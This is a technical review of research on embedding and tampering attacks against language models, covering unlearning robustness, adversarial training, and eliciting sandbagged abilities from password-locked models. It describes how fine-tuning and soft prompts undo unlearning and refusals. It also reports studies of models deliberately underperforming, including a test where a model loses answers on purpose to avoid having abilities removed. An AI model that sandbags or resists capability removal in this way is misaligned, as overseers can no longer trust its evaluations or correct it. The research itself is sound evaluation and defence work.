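Che and colleagues used eight unlearning methods to remove biology knowledge that people could misuse from a language model. They saved eight versions of the model during each training run and added one publicly released model, for a total of 65. They gave all 65 a multiple-choice biology test, on which the original model scored 70% and guessing would score about 25%. They measured an attack's success by how many percentage points it added to the score.

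Five of the attacks used only text. The other six, which Che and colleagues call tampering attacks, changed something inside the model:

- One shifted token embeddings and one shifted activations at layer 5.
- One removed the least important 15% of the weights (pruning).
- Three briefly retrained the weights (fine-tuning), either on Wikipedia text unrelated to the test (benign fine-tuning) or on biology papers (adversarial fine-tuning, in a LoRA version and a full version).

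The embedding attack applied the same set of shifts to the sentence that introduces every question, so it couldn't store a separate answer for each question. Che and colleagues also limited the length of the shifts. The table shows the scores for the original model and for the best version from four of the methods.

| Unlearning method | No attack | Best text attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
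| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Random misdirection (RMU) | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

The last method resisted every attack fairly well, but the resulting model often struggled to write fluently.

Che and colleagues next used principal component analysis, which finds combinations of attacks whose success rises and falls together across models. Three combinations explained 89% of the variation. If the eleven attacks had been unrelated and equally variable, three would have explained about 27%.

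This result is less surprising than it sounds, because five of the eleven attacks used text, with success rates that correlated with each other at 0.78 to 0.97, and almost all the models came from just eight training runs. Che and colleagues suggest in the main text that the attacks exploit related mechanisms, but in an appendix they take the weaker correlations between tampering and text attacks as a sign of different mechanisms. Success rates can't show which is right, because two attacks that work in different ways could both succeed on a model whose unlearning was superficial.

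### Predicting text attacks and bounding them

The embedding attack did tend to work better on models that were weaker against text. Che and colleagues report a positive correlation between its success and that of the best text attack, with a p-value near zero. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a company's summary of the paper, lists these figures:

| Attack | Correlation with the best text attack | Share of text attacks it matched or beat |
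|---|---|---|
| Embedding shifts | 0.58 | 54% |
| Activation shifts | 0.66 | 72% |
| Pruning | 0.87 | 20% |
| Benign fine-tuning | 0.84 | 51% |
| Better of the two adversarial fine-tuning attacks | −0.16 | 98% |

With a correlation of 0.58, the embedding attack's success accounts for about a third of the variation in the best text attack's success (0.58² = 0.34).

A stronger attack isn't necessarily a better predictor of which models are weak to text attacks. Pruning was the best predictor, although most text attacks did more damage. Adversarial fine-tuning matched or beat the best text attack on 64 of the 65 models, which makes it a cautious estimate of the worst that text can do, but it didn't show which models were weakest to text. For example, tampering raised the score of the representation-rerouting model by 40 points and that of the RMU model by 31, but the best text attack raised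 them by 2 and 8, reversing the order. In *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, a talk about the study, Casper (2025) recommends pruning as a proxy and fine-tuning as a conservative estimate.

The embedding attack was not guaranteed to be stronger than the text attacks, and it beat only about half of them. Unrestricted vectors can do anything that tokens in the same positions can, but Che and colleagues limited the shifts and applied them to an existing sentence, while the text attacks could add new tokens.

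The p-value also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Che and colleagues warn that their models aren't independent and that they use p-values only as a rough guide. A correlation of 0.58 would arise by chance less than once in a million times with 65 independent models, but about 13% of the time with eight. Versions from the same training run are only partly independent, so the strength of the evidence lies between these extremes.

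Some of the correlation could come from differences in how much each version had forgotten. A version saved early in training might still score 65%, which leaves every attack little room to raise the score. Che and colleagues reduced this problem by giving less weight to models with poor unlearning. These differences probably aren't the main explanation. If they were, the success of adversarial fine-tuning, which restored most of the lost knowledge, should also have correlated strongly with the success of text attacks.

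Che and colleagues tested whether tampering attacks add useful information for a developer who already has some text attacks. They predicted the success of the best text attack from small sets of other attacks, and checked each prediction on models from an unlearning method they had left out. With sets of four attacks, allowing tampering attacks raised the correlation between predicted and actual success from 0.77 to 0.83. The most accurate set of three contained two text attacks and the embedding attack, although four other sets were almost as accurate. Tampering attacks didn't consistently improve predictions of text attacks' average success.

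### Attacks that most of the team had not seen

Developers worry most about attacks that don't exist yet. To imitate one, team members from the UK AI Security Institute ran a private text attack whose details their coauthors didn't know. Correlations with this attack were weaker than before, and only pruning and benign fine-tuning still had p-values near zero. Adversarial fine-tuning matched or beat the private attack on 60 of the 65 models.

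The embedding attack therefore predicted known text attacks better than it predicted the text attack most like an unforeseen one. The results also weakened when Che and colleagues used a different set of biology questions from the institute and adjusted for each model's score on the original test. Most tampering attacks then predicted little.

These experiments concern knowledge that developers tried to remove. A chatbot that refuses to write a phishing email still knows how to write one, so it is more like the nine other versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that Che and colleagues attacked. Eight of these refuse harmful requests, and the ninth is an uncensored model. The success of tampering attacks did not clearly correlate with that of the five text attacks, but with nine models, a correlation must exceed about 0.67 to be unlikely to arise by chance. Tampering success did correlate with the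 success of Cascade, a private multi-message attack from Haize Labs, but nine models are too few for either result to be strong evidence.

### Training against embedding perturbations

Researchers can also test the link by making a model more resistant to embedding attacks and checking whether it becomes more resistant to text attacks too. This avoids some problems of comparing existing models, because the researchers decide what changes.

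Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, did this with five models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. During training, they repeatedly searched for small shifts *δ* to the embeddings *E*(*x*) of a harmful request *x* that made a harmful reply more likely. They then adjusted the weights to reduce

log p(harmful reply | *E*(*x*) + *δ*) − log p(refusal | *E*(*x*) + *δ*) − log p(good reply | ordinary request)

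The first two terms train the model to refuse despite the shift, and the last keeps it useful on ordinary requests. Each token's shift could be at most 5% to 10% of the length of an average token embedding.

Models trained against embedding perturbations became much more resistant to three kinds of text attack, although their training included no text attacks. Producing a training example took less than a hundredth of the computation required by an earlier method that searched for attack text. Xhonneux and colleagues conclude that robustness to embedding perturbations can carry over to text.

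The experiment is good evidence that training can improve resistance to both embedding and text attacks. It is weaker evidence that embedding attacks can rank models by their resistance to text attacks, because the training also taught the models to refuse harmful requests in general, which could by itself improve both kinds of resistance.

### What embedding training leaves out

*MIXAT* (2025) tests four models against a wider range of attacks and compares three kinds of training. The first perturbs embeddings, as Xhonneux and colleagues did. The second uses harmful requests that another model has paraphrased to be more persuasive. The third perturbs the embeddings of paraphrased requests in half of the training batches and of the original requests in the other half. The table shows how often attacks on Llama3-8B succeeded.

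| Attack | No extra training | Embedding perturbations | Paraphrases | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized string added to the request (GCG) | 47.5% | 7.5% | 52.5% | 22.5% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 82.5% | 5.0% | 40.0% | 0% |
| Persuasive paraphrases (PAP) | 45.0% | 30.0% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Repeated rewriting by a model (PAIR) | 67.5% | 70.0% | 22.5% | 2.5% |
| At least one of seven tests | 90.0% | 82.5% | 70.0% | 25.0% |

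The seven tests include asking directly. Each percentage comes from 40 requests, so one request changes it by 2.5 points.

Embedding training worked well against attacks that add text to a request but not against PAIR, which rewords it, probably because small shifts around the original wording don't prepare a model for very different wording. Paraphrase training had nearly the opposite strengths. Similarly, training image classifiers against either on-manifold or pixel attacks gave little protection from the other.

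The bottom row is the best measure of overall safety, since an attacker needs only one method to work. Across the four models, at least one attack succeeded on 67.5% to 92.5% of requests after embedding training, 70% to 100% after paraphrase training, and 7.5% to 25% after training on both. Much of the improvement comes from including both kinds of attack. On Llama3-8B, alternating between them without combining them in the same input reduced the figure to 37.5%.

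Embedding training can therefore improve a model's resistance to embedding attacks much more than its resistance to text attacks. A good result on an embedding test is weaker evidence of resistance to text attacks if the developer trained the model on similar embedding attacks. Few of the models in the study by Che and colleagues had such training, so the study's correlation may overstate how well the test would work once developers optimized for it.

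The trained models also refused many harmless requests. Llama3-8B originally answered 98% of 250 harmless questions designed to detect overcautious models. It answered 48.4% after training on embedding attacks and 40.0% after training on both kinds of attack, so some of the protection came from refusing too much.

### A theory for a much simpler model

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, ask why training on perturbed embeddings should help against text at all. They study a model that receives *N* worked examples of a linear rule, each an input and its output, and has to predict the output for a new input. A matrix turns the inputs into embeddings. During training, an attacker can shift each example's embedding by up to *ε*. At test time, the attacker can instead shift the last *M* inputs themselves by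 up to *ρ*. Fu and Wang prove that

expected worst-case error ≤ *A* × (1 + *Mρ*²/*N*²) × (*σ*₁⁴ + … + *σ*_d⁴) / (*σ*_min⁴ + *ε*⁴) + *B*

where *A* and *B* are constants and the *σ*s measure how much the embedding matrix stretches inputs in different directions. For a given embedding matrix, a larger *ε* makes the bound smaller. Training against larger embedding shifts therefore lowers the guaranteed limit on the damage from input attacks, although the actual error need not fall with it.

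A one-dimensional case shows how this works. With many examples and inputs of variance 1, the formula that Fu and Wang derive for the trained model reduces to

prediction = *σ*² / (*σ*² + *ε*²) × (average of input × output) × new input

Suppose *σ* is 1, the new input is 1 and the correct answer is 2. Without an attack, the average is about 2. Suppose an attacker can move the average by up to 6 in either direction.

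| *ε* in training | Prediction without an attack | Largest error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 2.4 |

Training makes the model respond less to its examples, so an attacker who alters them has less influence. But the model also becomes less accurate when nobody is attacking it. Against a weaker attacker, who can move the average by only 1, training with an *ε* of 1 would increase the largest error from 1 to 1.5.

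The proof depends on strong assumptions. The model has one layer of linear attention, which lacks the exponentials of ordinary attention, and both the inputs and the rules are drawn from normal distributions. Training starts from weights of a particular form and minimizes an upper bound on the true loss. The embeddings also can't have more dimensions than the inputs. Language models meet this condition if each vocabulary token counts as an input dimension.

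The more important limitation is that the test-time attack is also a continuous shift of limited size, while a text attacker can only replace whole tokens. The theorem therefore explains how protection can pass from one continuous space to another through a linear map, but not how protection against small shifts extends to a completely different sentence, the case in which embedding training failed on Llama3-8B.

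Fu and Wang also propose making the stretching factors more equal during training. On two models, the quality of ordinary replies improved greatly, while protection weakened slightly in most cases. But Fu and Wang also reduced the weight on the safety part of the training objective from 0.5 to 0.1, which alone could explain the improvement. On Llama-3.1-8B, their method produced worse replies than ordinary embedding training. These results only weakly support applying the theory to real language models.

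### How well the gains hold up

Embedding training looks more effective in Fu and Wang's experiments than in *MIXAT*. They tried six text attacks on each of six models, and embedding training lowered the success rate in 35 of the 36 cases. PAIR's success rate, for instance, fell from 56.0% to 12.2% on Mistral-7B and from 41.8% to 5.0% on Llama-3.1-8B. The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because Fu and Wang report an average over repeated attempts, whereas the bottom row of the Llama3-8B table counts a request as broken if any attack works.

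Embedding training also made some models much worse at answering ordinary requests, which makes their lower attack success rates less meaningful. Fu and Wang had another language model compare each model's replies to such requests with those of an older model. Mistral-7B won 91% of these comparisons before embedding training and 16% afterwards, while Qwen2.5-7B fell only from 91% to 77%.

Latent adversarial training, which perturbs activations in later layers instead of token embeddings, has had mixed results too. *MIXAT* reports that at least one attack succeeded on 40% of requests with a publicly released Llama3-8B model trained this way, but on 67.5% with a model retrained using the public code. When Che and colleagues tested RMU unlearning, the best text attack raised the score by 7 points with latent adversarial training and 8 without it, and the best tampering attack raised it by 32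 points with the training and 31 without. Casper, who helped develop the technique, says it improved robustness but didn't solve the problem as he had hoped it would.

Retraining a model can also remove its resistance to text attacks. Within 16 training steps, Che and colleagues recovered more than 30 points of biology performance from every unlearned model that had remained useful. For six of the eight unlearning methods, a single step recovered more than 25 points. This matters mainly for models with public weights, since people who can only chat with a model can't retrain it.

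### When almost every embedding attack succeeds

Embedding attacks can rank models only if they succeed more often on some than on others. With no limit on the vectors, these attacks nearly always succeed, as Chen and colleagues found with unlearning and Schwinn and colleagues found with refusals. If an attack succeeds 99% of the time on one model and 100% on another, the difference may be chance, even if one of the models is far easier to break with text.

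Researchers can make the test more informative by limiting the attack. Che and colleagues limited the length of the shifts, and Easley and Farquhar limited the number of coordinates an attacker controls. But the result depends on the limit they choose. Suppose one model starts to fail when shifts reach 2% of an average token embedding's length and another when they reach 8%. A test at 1% breaks neither model and a test at 10% breaks both, so only a limit between 2% and 8% separates them. The smallest shift that breaks a model is therefore a better measure than the success rate at one arbitrary limit.

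The attack's settings also matter, because an optimizer that works well on one model may work badly on another. *TamperBench* (2026), a framework for testing resistance to changes in activations and weights, tries many settings for each pair of attack and model. It also measures the model's usefulness, to catch defenses that resist attacks by making the model worse overall.

### From one base model to others

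All the models in the study by Che and colleagues descend from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model by current standards. They share a tokenizer and an architecture, and most of their weights are probably similar, so embedding shifts of the same length are roughly comparable across them. The average length of a token embedding varies widely between model families. Dividing the length of a shift by that average corrects for the difference in scale, but models may still respond more or less strongly to shifts of the same relative size.

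Weakness to embedding attacks could correlate perfectly with weakness to text attacks within each model family, and the correlation could still nearly disappear across families. Suppose an embedding attack adds 10, 20 and 30 points to the scores of three models from one family, and the best text attack adds 2, 4 and 6. In a second family, the embedding attack adds 50, 60 and 70 points, and the best text attack adds 1, 3 and 5. The correlation is 1 within each family but only 0.09 across all six models, because the second family is more sensitive to embedding shifts but no weaker to text attacks.

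In the training experiments, embedding training improved resistance to at least some text attacks in every model family tested, including Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. The link between the two kinds of attack is therefore probably not specific to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. But those experiments compare each model with its own earlier version. To find out whether embedding attacks predict which of two unrelated models is safer against text attacks, researchers would have to repeat the comparison by Che and colleagues on many independently trained models.

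## What red-teamers and evaluators can conclude from a soft prompt

A red-teamer attacks a model to find out how it fails, and an evaluator measures what it can do. Even if both run the same soft prompt and get the same output, what each can conclude depends on which of the four targets they care about.

| Target | What a success supports | What a failure supports |
|---|---|---|
| Tendency | Almost nothing | A low rate on similar ordinary requests, if the search was thorough |
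| Capability | The model has the ability, if the soft prompt works on new questions and fails on models that lack it | The model lacks the ability, if the same search reliably finds hidden abilities elsewhere |
| Mechanism | Some route through the model leads to the behavior | Very little |
| Vulnerability to text attacks | A reason to search harder for text that works | Some reassurance, if the search was thorough |

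### Counting vectors

*Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, by the independent researcher Ross Nordby, proposes a measure that is finer than success or failure. For a given model, task and target loss *T*,

conditional distance = smallest *n* for which the loss with *n* vectors ≤ *T*

Many tasks have no obvious target loss. For these, Nordby looks for the point where adding vectors stops helping, which is the smallest *n* for which

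loss with *n* vectors − loss with *n* + 1 vectors ≤ *ε*

where *ε* is the smallest improvement worth counting. (The paper prints the subtraction the other way round, apparently by mistake, since almost any *n* would then qualify.)

The procedure trains a separate soft prompt of each length on many examples of the task, then measures the loss on examples not used in training. For pathfinding and chess, a small network produced the vectors from extra information, such as the chess players' ratings. The table gives some of the losses, where lower is better. The chess results are for a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, and the others are for one with 410 million.

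| Task | No vectors | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict text like the training data | 2.64 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 |
| Repeat one token | 19.8 | 0.158 | 0.0003 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeat a nine-token phrase | 15.46 | 2.82 | 1.82 | 0.557 | 0.0023 |
| Skip ahead eight tokens | 12.3 | 7.48 | 7.26 | 7.16 | 7.10 |
| Find a path through a grid | 3.69 | 1.08 | 0.635 | 0.544 | 0.588 |
| Predict chess moves | 2.40 | 1.66 | 1.41 | 1.20 | 1.01 |

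Soft prompts didn't improve ordinary text prediction, as expected, because training had already optimized the model for it. A large improvement would have been a warning that the model was predicting worse than it could. The model needed almost no prompting to repeat a token. On chess, the loss kept falling up to 1,024 vectors, where it reached 0.91, but the model still struggled to produce legal moves. Nordby suggests that the extra vectors mostly improved surface features such as the format of the moves, so a falling loss need not mean that a soft prompt has uncovered a skill.

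Another experiment tested a stand-in for jailbreaking on TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. Chat training had made the model slightly worse at predicting web text. Giving the chat version and the original a 64-vector soft prompt each reduced the gap between them from 0.0245 to 0.0087. A soft prompt could undo much of the effect of chat training on this measure, though the chat version still produced dialogue more often.

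Nordby had little computing power and stopped most runs before they had converged, which affects the counts. On the grid task, 64 vectors did worse than 16, although the longer prompt should be able to do at least about as well. With TinyLlama, the first vector raised the loss, but by the fourth it was lower than at the start, so applying the second formula literally would mean stopping at zero vectors. Very long soft prompts also depend on the model's ability to attend to all of their vectors.

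### When the count is useful

According to Nordby, a behavior is "natural" to the model if a soft prompt of only one vector can produce it. But Chen and colleagues used one vector to force random characters as output, and the number of vectors needed didn't distinguish models that had learned the facts from models that hadn't.

These results rule out using the count to check for specific facts when the optimizer's target contains the answer, but not Nordby's own procedure, which optimizes over many examples and tests on new ones. There is weak evidence that the count can track accessibility. On the model that had supposedly forgotten Harry Potter, Chen and colleagues needed an average of 4.1 vectors when they put questions in a chat format and 6.5 when they put two line breaks after them. The chat format was also the one in which questions reworded by hand brought out all the forgotten information.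 But the difference in counts wasn't statistically significant, and it shows that the count can vary with formatting even when the model's knowledge is fixed.

The number of soft-prompt vectors needed to elicit a behavior is most useful for comparing tasks within one model, or successive versions of a model on one task. If compliance with harmful requests took two vectors before safety training and 40 afterwards, with the same optimizer and number of steps, the training probably made compliance harder to elicit. Comparisons between model families are less reliable because some models can extract more information from each vector.

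### A worked example with Bayes' rule

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can find security flaws in unfamiliar code, and initially puts the chance that it can at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The numbers in this example are invented.

In one test, the evaluator optimizes a separate soft prompt for each program, using a target output that names the program's flaw. This succeeds on 95% of models that can find flaws and 95% of models that can't. A success therefore multiplies the odds that the model can find flaws by 95/95, or 1, and the probability stays at 20%.

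In a better test, the evaluator optimizes a single soft prompt on some programs and tries it on others. This succeeds on 80% of models with the ability and 4% of those without it. A success therefore multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by 80/4, or 20, raising them from 1:4 to 5:1. Only success in this second test is evidence of the ability, though the model's output may look the same in both.

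| Test | Success rate with the ability | Success rate without it | Probability of the ability after a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target contains the answer | 95% | 95% | 20% | 20% |
| New programs | 80% | 4% | 83% | 5% |
| New programs, with the ability well hidden | 10% | 4% | 38% | 19% |

In the last row, something in the model makes the ability hard for the optimizer to find, so a failed search is very weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. To know which row applies, the evaluator needs to test the search on models whose abilities are already known.

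### Models that hide what they can do

Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse on a test than one could. Researchers often study it with password-locked models, which they train to do badly unless the input contains a password. Since the password reveals the model's full ability, researchers can use these models to measure how often an elicitation method finds a hidden ability that they know is there.

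*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared several methods for eliciting hidden abilities from models. According to the summary in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), fine-tuning recovered the abilities, prompting sometimes did, and activation steering failed, but only fine-tuning worked for writing code.

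Le and colleagues think steering failed because of how researchers did it. They took the direction *v*, of length 1, that separates the model's average activation when it answers honestly from its average when it sandbags. Instead of adding a multiple of *v*, they set the activation's value along *v* to the honest average *t*:

new *h* = *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v* + *tv*

In Qwen2.5-1.5B, this value was −28 when the model was locked and 68 when the password unlocked it. Accuracy stayed low until the value reached roughly 31, about 61% of the way, and then rose sharply. A smaller push has little effect, as does setting the value to zero, another common technique. Setting it to the honest average at five layers recovered 94% to 101% of the lost accuracy across eleven password-locked models, about as much as fine-tuning did.

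But an auditor doesn't have the password and may not know whether there is anything to unlock. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested this situation at the UK AI Security Institute. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and another team had to identify those two. The auditors first relied mainly on prompting, trying 16 additions to the system prompt, including a prayer and instructions to do badly. They classified only one of the five models correctly. With these additions, some harmless models improved more than Cedar, a sandbagging model trained to imitate a weaker one.

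The auditors did better once they could fine-tune the models on a single correct demonstration of each task. This brought out Cedar's full ability, and a later test did the same for Oak, the other sandbagging model. But fine-tuning also raised a harmless model's score on difficult science questions by 10 points, and it raised Oak's score on hacking challenges by about 35 points, compared with only 13 from its password. In tic-tac-toe, most models came close to a perfect score through answer forcing in the weights, because the opponent always responded in the same way and they could repeat the winning game from the demonstration.

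Fine-tuning can also fail to reveal an ability the model has. *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) tested two password-locked Mistral models. With five worked examples in the prompt, the models scored 58% and 51%, but after full fine-tuning they scored 28% and 18%. The fine-tuning examples came from a general-knowledge test, which may not have been close enough to the locked questions. Taylor and colleagues also found that training Oak on other tasks didn't improve its hacking score. When Niyigaba and colleagues instead told models to underperform, fine-tuning beat worked examples in three of four models.

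### The missing test of soft prompts

A soft prompt could combine some advantages of both methods, since gradient descent finds it without changing the model's weights. But Taylor and colleagues didn't test soft prompts, and neither did Niyigaba and colleagues. The summary of *The Elicitation Game* by Le and colleagues mentions only prompting, steering and fine-tuning.

Le and colleagues tested a universal soft prompt on one especially difficult model, a password-locked version of Qwen2.5-1.5B. They had also trained it with circuit breaking, which diverts the model's activations whenever the password is missing. The soft prompt recovered at most 2% of the lost accuracy. Their own method made accuracy slightly worse, and even fine-tuning recovered no more than 19%. Yet with the password, the model's accuracy was still within four points of the original model's.

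This is direct evidence against Nordby's claim that a model trained by gradient descent can't hide its workings from soft prompts. The model had the ability and some text brought it out, but the optimizer didn't find an input that did. This is only one result from a small model, and Le and colleagues give few details of how they trained the soft prompt. They also note that embedding attacks on individual requests have overcome circuit breaking in models that refuse harmful requests. On a multiple-choice test, though, an attack on an individual question could simply force the right letter.

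Their results also show why the choice of score matters. On a circuit-broken model that Hofstätter and colleagues released, the steering method seemed to recover 89% of the lost accuracy when the researchers checked only which answer letter the model favored. When the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and the recovery fell to 35%. A soft prompt that raises a multiple-choice score might likewise leave the model unable to do anything useful with the knowledge.

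The obvious next experiment is to run the same soft-prompt search on ordinary password-locked models and on harmless ones. Cedar would be a good locked model to test because its password is three tokens that Llama's original training never used, placed before the system prompt. Three vectors in that position could copy the tokens' embeddings exactly, so Cedar's conditional distance from its full ability is at most about three. If a search with three vectors in that position failed, the failure would be due to the optimizer. Tests on harmless models would show how often the search raises scores when there is nothing to unlock. One harmless model in the auditing game, Yew, was a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 300 added layers that do nothing. Together, these tests would supply measured values for the two success rates in the Bayes example.

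Evaluators could also keep dangerous answers out of the optimization by optimizing a soft prompt on harmless questions and testing it on dangerous ones. Le and colleagues found that a direction fitted to school science questions also brought out hidden knowledge of hazardous biology. But a failure would be hard to interpret, because a model like Oak might hide only the dangerous skill.

### Repairing a weakness

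A developer who finds a successful soft prompt may want to study how it works inside the model and strengthen whatever failed. Strengthening it requires knowing how the prompt caused the behavior, which the prompt's success alone doesn't show.

Similar behavior can have different causes. Le and colleagues made models sandbag through instructions, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and found that the resulting directions were nearly perpendicular to one another. When they applied the direction from instructed sandbagging to a model with a fine-tuned password lock, they recovered almost none of the lost accuracy. Soft prompts and text may likewise get past a refusal through different mechanisms, so a developer who blocks the one soft prompts use might leave the model fully vulnerable to text attacks. The developer could check by testing the repaired model with new text attacks.

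### Who can supply the vectors

The practical risk depends on what an attacker can feed into the model. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) explains that researchers had mostly ignored embedding attacks because commercial services usually accept only text. But anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and feed it embeddings directly, so a successful embedding attack on such a model is a risk even if no text has the same effect.

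A soft prompt attack adds risk only if it gives attackers something they don't already have. An attacker who needs the complete dangerous instructions as the optimizer's target gains nothing when the model repeats them. An attack that gets correct instructions by targeting only an opening phrase is much more worrying. Chen and colleagues warn of cases in between, where part of an answer might be enough to get the rest.

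A failed embedding attack is weak evidence that an open-weight model is safe, because an attacker with the weights can also fine-tune the model, as Che and colleagues did to undo unlearning. Developers should therefore test fine-tuning attacks as well as soft prompts before releasing weights.

If people can reach a model only through text, a successful soft prompt is indirect evidence of risk. Che and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between the success of soft prompt attacks and text attacks. A red-teamer can use a successful soft prompt to decide where to spend more effort on text attacks, but shouldn't report it as a jailbreak that users could carry out. Attackers could use soft prompts directly if someone stole the weights, or if the company running the model let customers submit their own embedding vectors.

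Models that accept images or audio probably give an attacker more control than text-only models do, but less than a soft prompt would. An attacker can change a picture's pixels in very small steps, which gives much finer control than replacing words. But the picture has to pass through an encoder, which can produce only some of the vectors that a soft prompt can use. As with text, a successful soft prompt doesn't prove that a picture could do the same. Evaluators can test this by optimizing the pixels instead of the vectors, saving the result as an ordinary image file and uploading it as a user would. An outsider without the weights would also have to find the picture without the model's gradients.

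### Compliance under attack and ordinary behavior

A successful attack reveals little about how often a model misbehaves on ordinary requests, because unrestricted attacks succeed on nearly every model, including those that rarely misbehave. A failed attack is more informative. If a thorough search can't find a soft prompt that makes a model comply with a set of requests, people who make similar requests in ordinary words will probably rarely succeed.

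Finding a text prompt with the same effect would show that the model has the capability and, if an outsider could have found the prompt, that the model is vulnerable to text attacks. Its relevance to the model's tendency depends on how often people write something like it. A string of gibberish that nobody would type adds almost nothing to the rate of compliance in normal use. Suppose instead that the soft prompt works like the phrase "for our staff security training". If 2% of people who ask for a phishing email add such a phrase, and the chatbot complies with 90% of those requests, they alone bring its compliance rate across all phishing requests to 0.02 × 0.9, or 1.8%.

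Researchers can also measure tendency directly with ordinary text. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes a test of whether a model is inclined to sandbag. The prompt contains harmless data-analysis questions and a claim that anyone who can answer them could also falsify research results. The prompt also includes the claims that the model has answered ten questions correctly and that models with more than ten correct answers will have some abilities removed. A model that treats this as true and acts to keep those abilities has a reason to get the next question wrong.

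To detect sandbagging, evaluators have to know how well the model could have done, and a soft prompt might help them estimate that. But if the soft prompt taught the model something about the task, a model that hadn't been sandbagging would look as if it had.
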